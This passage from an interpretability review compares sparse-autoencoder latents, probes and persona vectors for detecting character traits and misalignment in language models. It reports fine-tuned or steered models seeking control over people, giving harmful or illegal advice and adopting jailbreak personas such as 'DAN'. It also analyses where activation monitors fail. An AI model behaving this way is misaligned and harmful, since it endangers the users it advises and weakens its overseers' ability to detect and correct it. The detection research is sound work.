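A combination of latents might detect a trait better than a single latent. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one statement follows from another and whether a tweet is happy. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each prompt and repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B.

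Each SAE probe was a weighted sum of latent strengths, fitted to the labels. It used the 16 or 128 latents whose mean strengths differed most between the two classes. The SAE probes were compared with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations. These included logistic regression, which is a linear probe, but not contrastive directions, which AxBench found about as accurate as linear probes.

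For each task, the researchers selected the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. A practitioner would face the same choice, and selecting on validation data avoids crediting SAEs for wins on the test data that were due to chance.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes as an option slightly lowered average accuracy. This can happen because the method that does best on the validation data isn't always the best on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this result, since a large set of good labels leaves little room for improvement. They thought SAEs would be more useful under difficult conditions, because a probe limited to a short list of meaningful latents has fewer ways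 to fit chance patterns in the data.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Imbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to 50% corrupted training labels | No average improvement |
| Shifted inputs | Test examples in another language or an altered form, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

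In the last two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The most informative failure was a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. The latent was inactive on the French phrase, so it detected a narrower concept than they wanted. They also tried removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant. This recovered only a little of the lost accuracy, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

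These tests used only the last token, which is a poor fit for character because a trait can show anywhere in a response. On 60 of the tasks, the researchers built SAE probes from each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. These beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. But when the researchers let the ordinary probes use every token too, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. This may explain why an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for SAE probes.

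One result does favor latents. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. A latent not fitted to a set of labels can't learn their errors. This could matter for traits such as sycophancy, where a judge model may repeat the same mistake.

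### Latent #10 as a detector

The best detection result for a persona latent comes from Wang and colleagues. They found latent #10 by comparing misaligned models with the original GPT-4o, and noticed that it was active on jailbreak prompts. They suspected that it responded mainly to jailbreaks that tell the model to become a different character, rather than to others, such as those that present a harmful request as historical research.

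To test this, they took 15,000 jailbreak prompts that people had used in practice and 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each prompt described in detail an "atypical and transgressive" persona for the model to adopt. They scored each prompt by the latent's highest activation on any token. This score separated persona jailbreaks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with one of 0.93.

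These scores are far above the 0.695 that AxBench found for latents chosen by description, although nobody fitted latent #10 to the persona labels either. Wang and colleagues chose the latent by steering, so they did not rely on an automatic label.

The 0.93 is the more convincing of the two scores because it compares jailbreaks with one another, which reduces the effect of prompt length. Jailbreaks tend to be much longer than ordinary instructions, and a longer prompt has more tokens on which the latent could reach a high peak. But persona jailbreaks often share stock phrases, and Wang and colleagues did not report how well a word count or a contrastive direction would have done. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one latent distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 mostly by responding to punctuation, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a period.

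Even an AUROC of 0.96 could produce many false alarms in practice. Suppose that the readings for persona jailbreaks and benign prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.96 then means that the two averages are

√2 × 1.75 = 2.48

standard deviations apart, where 1.75 is the point below which 96% of a standard normal distribution lies. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and about 56% of persona jailbreaks exceed it. If one prompt in 1,000 is a persona jailbreak, a million prompts would produce about 560 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. Latent #10's real readings may not follow this pattern, but a single AUROC is clearly not enough to show that a monitor is practical.

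The test also covered only the prompt. If a model refuses to play the character, a high reading correctly identifies the request but gives no information about the model's own character.

### Detecting a misaligned model

Wang and colleagues could also usually tell misaligned models from aligned ones by one latent's average activation on one prompt. They measured how well this worked with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged models that are misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned models that the test flags. The AUPRC summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of misaligned models in the sample, so an AUPRC isn't directly comparable with an AUROC.

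The test was in-distribution because it used the same family of fine-tuned models the researchers had been studying. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the latents would identify a model that became misaligned in another way.

The researchers also used steering for detection. Steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 makes wrong advice easier for the model to predict, so the change in prediction can help tell wrong advice from correct advice. The AUPRC was 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 when the researchers averaged over 6,000 examples. A developer could use this method to screen training data before fine-tuning a model on it. The method measures how a text interacts with the latent's direction rather than how strongly the latent activates, so its accuracy may differ from that of the other tests.

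### Detection with persona vectors

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) built persona vectors for eight traits, including sycophancy, dishonesty and evil, in Qwen3.6-27B, and reports a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on held-out examples. This score is less impressive if the test examples are exaggerated in the same way as the training examples, because examples with and without the trait are then very easy to tell apart.

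Results on other text were harder to interpret. *Knowingly Wrong* used the directions to compare two sets of training documents about the same seven false claims. One set consistently projected further along the sycophancy direction, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations depending on the claim. But the model that wrote those documents was told to assert the claim and never qualify it. The researchers concede that the direction may have responded to this compliant tone rather than to anything that would misalign a model.

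*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a parallel to latent #10. In a model fine-tuned to be evil, responses to successful persona jailbreaks projected much further onto an evil persona vector than responses to plain malicious requests that failed. Because the jailbreaks both imposed a persona and succeeded, the high projections could reflect either the persona or the harmful content of the answers. Testing successful jailbreaks without a persona would help separate the two.

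### How far the general results carry over to character

Several studies come close to a direct comparison. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used contrasting instructions for three traits from the original persona vector work and ranked the latents associated with each trait. For evil, these included separate latents for playing evil characters, degrading people and acting as a jailbroken AI. The study concludes that the latents capture different aspects of the trait, but its focus is on describing traits rather than detecting them accurately. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) measures how accurately SAE-based scores detect sycophancy, but does not compare them with a persona vector.

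*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied latents in Gemma 3 4B while it answered as the assistant, played one of four roles or wrote a story. Role-played characters kept many of the assistant's latents and added others for style and concepts such as "dog" or "teacher". These results suggest that a single latent often captures only part of a character, whereas a contrastive direction can combine many parts in one reading.

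AxBench's 0.695 probably underestimates how accurately persona latents detect their traits. Researchers have usually selected these latents by steering and by reading many examples, so the 0.917 for latents chosen with labels may be a better guide. But latent #10 may be an unusually favorable case. If the dictionary splits a trait across many latents, a probe that combines them might detect it better than any single latent, though Kantamneni and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it to beat a probe on the raw activations.

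The contrastive direction's score of 0.942 on AxBench may overstate how well it detects character traits, because the benchmark's training and test examples were produced in almost the same way. A persona vector is derived from a model instructed to act out a trait, but it has to detect the trait in conversations without such instructions. Character also tends to be spread over a whole response, while many of AxBench's concepts concern particular words. It isn't clear which readout this difference favors.

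For a trait with good labeled examples, a contrastive direction is still the better first choice, since a single latent needs the same examples and detects general concepts slightly less accurately. Testing this directly on character traits would be fairly easy. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model with published SAEs, Vetter and colleagues found a latent much like OpenAI's toxic persona latent. Researchers could build an evil persona vector for the same layer, score the same unprompted answers with both, and compare the scores with human labels. The test would include answers that only describe or quote evil behavior.

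## What a reading from each instrument means

An accurate readout may still measure something other than what its name suggests. A direction labeled "cruelty" could respond to sarcasm, or to a novelist quoting a murderer, and still do well on a test that includes neither. To know what a reading means, researchers have to find out what raises it and how the model uses the direction.

Anyone can look up the instructions and rubric behind a contrastive direction to see what the researchers meant by its name. But the subtraction that produces the direction keeps everything that differed between the two groups of answers, including their tone, their vocabulary and whichever aspect of the trait the elicitation method brought out.

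A latent's label is a guess made after training, and a wrong label does not invalidate the readings. If researchers decide that a latent labeled "cruelty" tracks sarcasm instead, they can relabel it and reinterpret every reading they have already taken. They have to build a new contrastive direction, however, if they find that the one they have partly tracks sarcasm.

### A blend of cruelty and sarcasm

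Suppose that a model's dictionary has one latent for cruelty and one for sarcasm, and that their directions, *c* and *s*, have length 1 and are at right angles. A researcher tells the model to be cruel, and its cruel answers tend to be sarcastic as well. The resulting contrastive direction, scaled to length 1, is

*v* = 0.8*c* + 0.6*s*

Now compare the average activations of two models:

- cruelty 1, sarcasm 0: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8
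- cruelty 0, sarcasm 1.33: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.8

One model is cruel and the other is merely sarcastic, but they have the same reading. For the same reason, a change within one model may not alter its reading. If further training lowered the first model's cruelty to 0.4 and raised its sarcasm to 0.8, its reading would still be 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.8.

Reading the two latents separately would distinguish cruelty from sarcasm, and so would a second contrastive direction for sarcasm alone. The researcher could also prevent the blend by asking for sarcasm in both the cruel and the kind answers. If the average (cruelty, sarcasm) scores are (0.8, 0.6) for the cruel answers and (0, 0) for the kind ones, the difference is (0.8, 0.6). If the kind answers are equally sarcastic, they average (0, 0.6), and the difference is (0.8, 0), which contains only cruelty. This works only if the researcher suspects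 that sarcasm is the problem.

Mixing cruelty and sarcasm in one direction does no harm for some purposes. If cruel answers in real conversations are usually sarcastic too, the mixed direction may detect them better than one for cruelty alone. But it is a poor choice for finding out what is wrong with a model.

Latents can also be blends. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) describe a latent, from a dictionary of 4,096 latents, that activates on text about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. They could write its direction as a mixture of directions from a dictionary 32 times as large, which had separate latents for these subjects. A label based on a few of the mathematical examples would have missed the other two subjects.

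### Why OpenAI called latent #10 a toxic persona

Wang and colleagues base the label on three kinds of evidence about the text that activates the latent and two about how its direction affects the model's output.

They first examined the latent on web pages, because they had trained the dictionary on the GPT-4o base model. The latent was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking in a transcript about firing at mansions. Another example is a news article about the Ernies, an Australian award for the year's most sexist remarks. The article quotes offensive material to condemn it, so the latent can be highly active even when the writer disapproves of what the character said. The latent's activity also often peaks on a word that is harmless by itself.

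They then ran the chatbot on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The latent activated most strongly on jailbreak prompts, answers to them, and passages that users had called offensive. In one conversation, the user asks for a career counselor who disregards ethics and the law, and the assistant begins to play the part. These activations suggest that the latent kept roughly the same meaning after OpenAI turned the base model into a chatbot, which matters because all the later readings came from chatbots.

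In the jailbreak test, the latent responded more strongly to jailbreaks that give the model a transgressive character than to other jailbreaks, which would be unexpected if it tracked only harmful subjects. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues call it a persona latent, meaning that it represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait such as cruelty.

The fourth kind of evidence comes from steering. With the latent's direction added, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. Offered a single wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives, and it designed a religion based on power over others. This is good evidence that the direction can produce such a character. But Wang and colleagues had selected the latent for producing evil answers, so the style is more informative than the malice. A latent could have produced illegal advice in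 a bland, professional tone.

The last method, called the logit lens, multiplies the direction by the model's final matrix, as if no layers remained, to find the tokens the direction most directly favors. The top tokens include "killing", "attackers", "executions" and "assault", but also "allot" and "freeing". This is the weakest of the five methods, because the latent sits at the middle layer and half of the model's layers still have to act on it. It also works better for some of the ten latents than for others. It gives "miserable", "pathetic" and "dreadful" for scathing reviews, but "align", "mission" and "compose" for sarcastic advice, which don't suggest that label.

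### The model's character or somebody else's

In the web pages, chats and jailbreaks, the latent responds to bad characters in the text, whoever they are. A high reading during a conversation could therefore mean that the model is turning nasty, that the user has pasted in a villain's monologue, or that the model is summarizing a murder trial. This evidence cannot settle whether the latent also marks the model's own character.

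A better test is to keep the text the same and change the model. Wang and colleagues did this when they ranked latents by comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the same fine-tuning data. Latent #10 still rose sharply, so the difference must come from how the fine-tuned models processed the text. Subtracting the direction also reduced the misaligned answers those models gave to ordinary questions that didn't mention a villain. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the latent is involved in the character the model itself adopts, as well as in those it reads about.

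Some evidence for the persona account does not depend on latents. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong advice or insecure code. Before this training, the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak. Models rewarded for wrong advice named such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. Latent #10 was found in a different model, GPT-4o, so this evidence supports the persona account in general more than it supports the label given to that latent.

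Persona vectors have a similar ambiguity. Researchers build them from the model's own answers, so the positive examples show the model in character, but quoted text can also raise the projection. Averaging either readout over only the assistant's tokens excludes villains in the user's text, but not those the assistant writes about at the user's request. Researchers could run the same transcript through a trusted earlier version of the model and subtract its reading, which would cancel most of the text's effect.

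### Profiles of misbehavior

Even a correct label can be too broad. To see what kinds of misalignment the latents produce, Wang and colleagues used 179 prompts that test for several categories of misbehavior, such as illegal recommendations and factual errors. A model's scores across these categories form its misalignment profile.

Steering with different latents changed the model's behavior in different ways. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. A rise in that latent's activation is therefore a reason to test for malice first, and is weak evidence about whether the model is still factually reliable.

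The fine-tuned models had their own profiles of misalignment, none of which matched the profile of any single latent. The model trained on insecure code was less misaligned than the others in every category, and was notably less likely to give wrong answers. When it misbehaved, it tended to express a wish for control or to violate privacy, whereas the models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer illegal actions than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

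One possible reason is that each model combines several latents. Suppose steering with one latent makes 40% of answers illegal and none false, while steering with another makes 40% false and none illegal. A model with 20% of each matches neither latent, but its profile is halfway between theirs. Wang and colleagues did not report whether any weighted combination of latents reproduces a model's profile. Effects may not add up this way, since Zeng and colleagues found that steering with two trait directions at once often weakened one or both traits. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behavior.

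A single contrastive direction for "evil" would reduce all these differences to one number, but the contrastive method can produce more specific readouts. Wang and colleagues note that Soligo and colleagues found a general direction for misalignment, then used the same method to find directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

### Latents that split and latents with holes

A label may describe nearly everything that activates a latent and still mislead readers about when the latent is inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word, mainly in Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

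In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless, because someone who looks for both latents can add them together.

Absorption is harder to notice. One latent seemed to detect words that start with "s", with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", where a second latent, for forms of the word "short", activated instead. The second latent's direction contained a "starts with s" component about a fifth as large as the first latent's. Its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the first latent's usual activation, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that component. Setting the second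 latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the "starts with s" component from its direction, setting it to zero had little effect.

The pressure for sparsity causes this. Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *w* the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "short" is then *p* + *w*, and an SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

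- two latents, *p* and *w*, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2
- one latent with the direction (*p* + *w*)/√2 and a strength of √2, or about 1.41

If an SAE is trained with a penalty on the sum of activation strengths, its loss is lower when one latent represents "short" instead of two. If the number of active latents is fixed, the SAE can use the freed slot to reconstruct something else. In both cases, training favors a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short".

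Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the latent for the broader feature stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

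They warn that this makes latents unreliable for tracking behaviors such as bias or deception. A general latent for toxic characters might not activate on a notorious villain who has his own latent. The toxic-persona latent's accuracy on persona jailbreaks suggests that it doesn't miss a large share of them for this reason, but toxic characters also appear outside jailbreaks.

A contrastive direction has no such holes because the projection is always computed in full. In the example above, *p* + *w* has a projection of 1 onto *p*, the same as *p* alone. Researchers could get the same benefit from a latent by projecting onto its direction and ignoring its strength, since the broad latent's direction was still correct in Chanin and colleagues' artificial example. But they would lose the zeros that keep weak, irrelevant overlaps out of a latent's readings.

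Researchers disagree about how lasting the problem is. Chanin and colleagues doubt that changing an SAE's size or sparsity will solve it. Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is a stage that ends once the dictionary is large enough. In their example, a dictionary with only one latent available for pets has a latent that responds to every pet. With two, the best arrangement is one latent for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so the general latent disappears. With three, pets, dogs and cats can each have a separate latent, so the general latent returns.

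The latent that best matched the prefix "a" caught fewer examples in a mid-sized dictionary than in a smaller or larger one. In a dictionary of 512 latents, it caught 88 to 100% of examples for each of four two-letter prefixes, such as "ab" and "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048, it caught only 24 to 39% for three of the four, and in one of 131,072, it caught at least 93% for all four. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest, so too strict a limit on active latents may have caused it. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary.

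These results come from embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, and Peng and colleagues say the theory still needs testing on the residual stream. If it does apply there, OpenAI's dictionary may have too few latents active at once. It has 16 times as many latents as their largest dictionary, but only 64 are active at once, compared with 128 in theirs. But a single token probably involves fewer concepts than a whole text, so 64 may be enough.

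### How far to trust an automatic explanation

Two million latents are too many for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. The usual check is to test how well a label predicts which new passages will activate the latent. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this check to neurons instead of latents. GPT-4o-mini reads the passages on which a neuron is most active and describes what they have in common. Using only this description, it then predicts whether the neuron is active on each of 20 new passages. The neuron is active on half of them, and the score is the share of correct answers, so random guessing would average 0.5. Neurons in the study's sparse model averaged 0.866, compared with 0.565 in a small ordinary model.

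A label can pass this test and still be too broad. Suppose a latent responds only to sarcastic advice, but its label is "sarcasm". The ten active passages are all sarcastic, and ten silent passages drawn at random probably contain no sarcasm, so the judge gets 20 out of 20. If five of the silent passages were sarcastic film reviews, the judge would wrongly mark them active, and the score would fall to 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Close alternatives like these matter most for character traits, because the question is usually whether a latent tracks malice, sarcasm or fiction about malicious people.

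Labels also tend to describe a latent's strongest activations better than its typical ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower interpretability scores when the test uses only random passages than when it includes those with the strongest activations, though the latents still scored higher than the alternatives in the study. Most readings during monitoring will be moderate, and labels are least reliable in that range.

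Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good interpretability score shows that an SAE has captured something the model learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on these models' activations, had a Llama model explain 100 latents from each SAE, and tested whether it could use the explanations to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

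The explanations for the random models could still be correct. Even a random network gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for a word such as "freezer", and "the word 'freezer'" is then a correct and easily tested label. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains concepts such as personas. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries with random parts support the same conclusion, since they scored almost as well as ordinary ones.

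This objection has less force against latent #10. Unlike the simple latents of a random model, it has its strongest activations where a long passage shows a certain kind of character, with no fixed set of words. Wang and colleagues also read the examples themselves and tested the latent by steering. The objection is more serious for searches like the one by Vetter and colleagues, who used descriptions to decide which latents to test.

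### Examples or weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, criticize explanations based on activating examples. Such an explanation describes the text on which a latent activates, so it establishes only a correlation. It doesn't show how the model's computation would change if the latent were inactive.

One proposal is to interpret a latent from the weights. Multiplying the latent's encoder row by the model's table of input token embeddings shows which tokens would activate it. Multiplying its direction by the model's final matrix shows which next tokens it makes more likely, as in the logit lens. A third calculation shows how the direction would affect which earlier tokens the model attends to in the next layer. None of these calculations requires example texts or a language model to interpret them.

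Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents passed on average, with the fewest in the middle layers. The share depends on cutoffs set at the median of one layer, but the dip in the middle layers remained when they moved the cutoffs. They also checked the predictions by setting latents to zero. In 88 to 100% of pairs, zeroing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than zeroing a comparable latent did.

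Liu and Deng confirmed in the same way that other latents had specialized effects on attention. Such a latent might be active on passages with a clear theme, and get a sensible label, even though its main effect is to make the model attend to an earlier part of the text.

Latent #10's nearest tokens deserve little weight because the pass rate in the middle layers is low. But the test suits latents for single words, such as the different spellings of "http". "Killing", "attackers" and "executions" are related in meaning but spelled quite differently, so a persona latent could fail the test and still represent a persona. For abstract traits, activating examples are a better source of labels, and steering with the latent or setting it to zero is a better way to find out what it does. Unlike these methods, the attention calculation might show whether later layers use latent #10 differently when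 the assistant is speaking than when it is quoting someone else.

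## Whether the readouts hold after fine-tuning and retraining

A readout that is accurate and correctly labeled on one version of a model may mislead on the next. Developers fine-tune their models repeatedly and need readings they can compare across versions. Anthropic, for example, proposes measuring persona vectors during training to detect a shift toward flattery or other unwanted traits. This works only if a change in the reading comes from a change in the model's character rather than in how well the vector measures it.

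Fine-tuning can change how the model represents a trait, so that the old direction represents something else. It can also leave the direction intact but raise, lower or stretch all the readings, so that an old threshold no longer fits. If researchers replace the readout with a newly built one, the two may disagree even on a model that hasn't changed.

### The crossed test

Researchers can separate a change of direction from a change of scale by building a direction on each version of the model and reading both versions with both directions. Both versions process the same finished answers, so that differences in what the models write aren't confused with differences in the readout.

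The numbers below are invented. Each pair gives the average projection of plain answers and then of flattering ones.

| | If only the zero point moves | If the direction turns |
|---|---|---|
| Old direction, old model | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| New direction, old model | 2 and 6 | 2 and 4.4 |
| Old direction, new model | 4 and 8 | 2 and 4.4 |
| New direction, new model | 4 and 8 | 2 and 6 |

When only the zero point moves, flattering answers still project 4 units further than plain ones, but every reading on the new model is 2 units higher. If a developer had set the monitor's threshold at 4, halfway between the two group averages on the old model, it would now flag about half of all plain answers, because their average has risen to 4. The direction still separates the two groups, so the developer only has to reset the threshold.

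When the direction rotates between the old model and the new one, each direction works best on the model it came from. In this example, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.6, and the gap along the old direction is only 2.4 on the new model instead of 4. A contrastive direction is the difference between two averages, so projecting the new difference onto the old unit vector multiplies its length by the cosine (4 × 0.6 = 2.4). The developer could rescale the readout to restore a gap of 4, but this would also amplify the noise.

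If the flattery reading goes up by 2 on every text, the test can't show whether the zero point moved or the model became more inclined to flatter. OpenAI treated a rise in latent #10 on identical text as a sign of misalignment, which was reasonable because the models also behaved badly. Without evidence from behavior, a developer needs to compare the model with a harmlessly trained one, since persona latents can also rise after harmless fine-tuning.

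### Persona vectors from the first weeks of a model's training

Nobody seems to have published the full crossed test for a persona vector, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how well early directions work on later models. They tried to build persona vectors at 17 points in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and succeeded within the first 0.22%. For Apertus-8B, they succeeded with the earliest released checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

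They then used these directions to steer the finished chat models. OLMo-3 went through three further stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Directions from very early in pretraining could still steer the model after all three.

The earliest of these directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. The similarity rose steadily during training, with the largest increases near the beginning. Two directions can therefore differ greatly and still push a model toward the same trait.

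Steering directions transferred better for some traits than for others. On OLMo-3, training on pairs of answers did the most to weaken steering toward evil and sycophancy, while fine-tuning on conversations weakened only steering toward impoliteness. On Apertus, evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining worked on the base model but had almost no effect on the chat model. The chat model might represent evil differently, or its later training might have made it counteract the steering. Steering results alone can't distinguish these explanations.

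A direction built with the same prompts can also represent a somewhat different mix of behaviors at each stage of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers used to build each direction by type, and found that cruelty for pleasure became more common early on in both OLMo-3 and Apertus. Among sycophantic answers, those that avoided addressing a problem directly became less common in OLMo-3 but not in Apertus.

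#### Why successful steering does not validate a reading

If an old direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the one the model now uses, pushing an activation 10 units along the old direction moves it 3 units along the current one. That may be enough to change the answer. The rest of the push is perpendicular to the current direction and may do little harm.

Suppose a researcher measures the trait with the old direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the current one. If the trait grows by 3 units along the current direction, the projection onto the old one rises by only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The part of the old direction perpendicular to the current one has length √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95, so an irrelevant change of 3 units along that part would move the projection by about 2.9, more than three times as much. The projection would therefore mostly reflect changes unrelated to the trait,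 even though steering along the old direction would still move the model toward it.

Steering also reveals nothing about the zero point, because adding a vector changes an activation by the same amount wherever it started. Moskvoretskii and colleagues even had to remove differences of scale before they could compare their results. The typical length of an activation varied substantially over pretraining, so they set each push to a fixed fraction of the typical length in the model they were steering:

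*h* ← *h* + *cμv*/‖*v*‖

Here *μ* is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer, and *c* is the fraction. A projection has no correction for activation length unless researchers add one. If activations double in length, a response's projection can double even though the response encodes the same mixture of concepts.

### A crossed test with truth probes

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) ran the full crossed test on 30 fine-tuned models, but its probes measured whether a statement is true, not whether a model shows a trait. The aim was to learn whether a model playing Charles Darwin only asserts that light travels through the "luminiferous aether" or also represents the claim internally as true.

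They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play historical, fictional and contemporary characters, using 300 in-character answers for each. They fitted a linear probe to the activations of the original model and of each fine-tuned copy on the same 800 true and 800 false statements. At layer 30, the fine-tuned models' probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original model's probe, so by this measure the fine-tuning barely changed the truth direction.

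The average scores still changed. The researchers scored 14,400 statements with every combination of model and probe. A higher score means that the probe classifies a statement as true with more confidence.

| | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Fine-tuned models | −1.24 | −1.61 |

With the original probe, fine-tuning lowered the average score by 0.35. Switching to a retrained probe lowered the original model's average score even more, by 0.43, although the two probes pointed in nearly the same direction. This can happen because a probe's score also depends on the length of its weight vector and on a constant, and retraining changes both. A contrastive direction scaled to length 1 has neither problem, but the activations it is applied to can still shift.

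The ranking of the statements changed much less than their scores. On the Darwin model, the original and retrained probes had a rank correlation of 0.99. A researcher could therefore use either probe to find which statements a model represents as more true, but would need to reset the scale before comparing average scores between models.

A stable direction may also not be useful. The researchers had fitted the probes to plain text, and when they put statements into a chat format, the probes for Llama's layers 24 to 30 separated true from false no better than chance, while the layer 56 probe still achieved an AUROC of 0.92. At layer 30, changing the format worsened the probe's performance far more than fine-tuning the model on a new character did.

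#### When training turns the direction

The cosine of 0.97 was measured at one layer after light training. At layer 56, the average for the same kind of fine-tuning was 0.82. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more thorough method called Open Character Training, which trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then fine-tunes it on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, the average cosine at layer 56 was 0.40.

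Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the cosine between the old and new truth probes was 0.58 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.49 in Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 in Qwen 2.5 14B. Sturgeon and colleagues contrast these with the 0.97 from playing characters, but for Llama the fairer comparison is with 0.82, because it and the 0.58 both come from layer 56. Misalignment still rotated the direction more than playing characters did, but by a much smaller margin.

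The character-trained models show how much depends on the scale. For each character, the researchers compared false claims that the person would have believed with false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They measured how much further training moved the first group toward "true", using the scale

(*s* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

where *s* is a statement's score and *f* and *t* are the average scores of known false and true statements. An average false statement is therefore at 0 and an average true one at 1. For the character-trained Llama models, the result depended heavily on which probe and which averages they used:

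| Probe direction | Averages that set the scale | Extra movement toward "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original model | 0.04 |
| Original | Character-trained model | 0.39 |
| Retrained | Character-trained model | 0.20 |

A researcher who kept the original probe and scale would have concluded that the training barely affected what the model represents as true. Resetting only the scale revealed a large change, because the old direction still carried the signal even though the direction had turned a long way during training.

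In the misaligned models, keeping the original probe and scale had the opposite effect. On statements that deny historical atrocities, they gave a rise of 0.48 in Llama and 0.52 in Qwen 3 8B, while the retrained versions gave 0.29 and 0.16. An old readout evidently has no fixed correction, so it's safest to report both versions and to trust a conclusion more if it holds under both.

A retrained probe may detect a different property that now separates the examples. Sturgeon and colleagues worried that their retrained probes had picked up the topics typical of a character's era. They found the direction that best separated the two groups of false claims, removed it from the activations and repeated the measurement. The extra movement shrank to 61% of its former size in Llama and 78% in Qwen 3 8B, so topic may explain some of it but not most.

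These results don't transfer directly to traits. A trait's direction might well be less stable than a direction for truth, because a model can use a representation of truth whoever is speaking, while flattery or cruelty is part of how a particular speaker behaves. Zeng and colleagues sorted 53 traits by how a model responds to steering, and they list whether their findings hold after fine-tuning as an open question.

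### When the model is playing someone else

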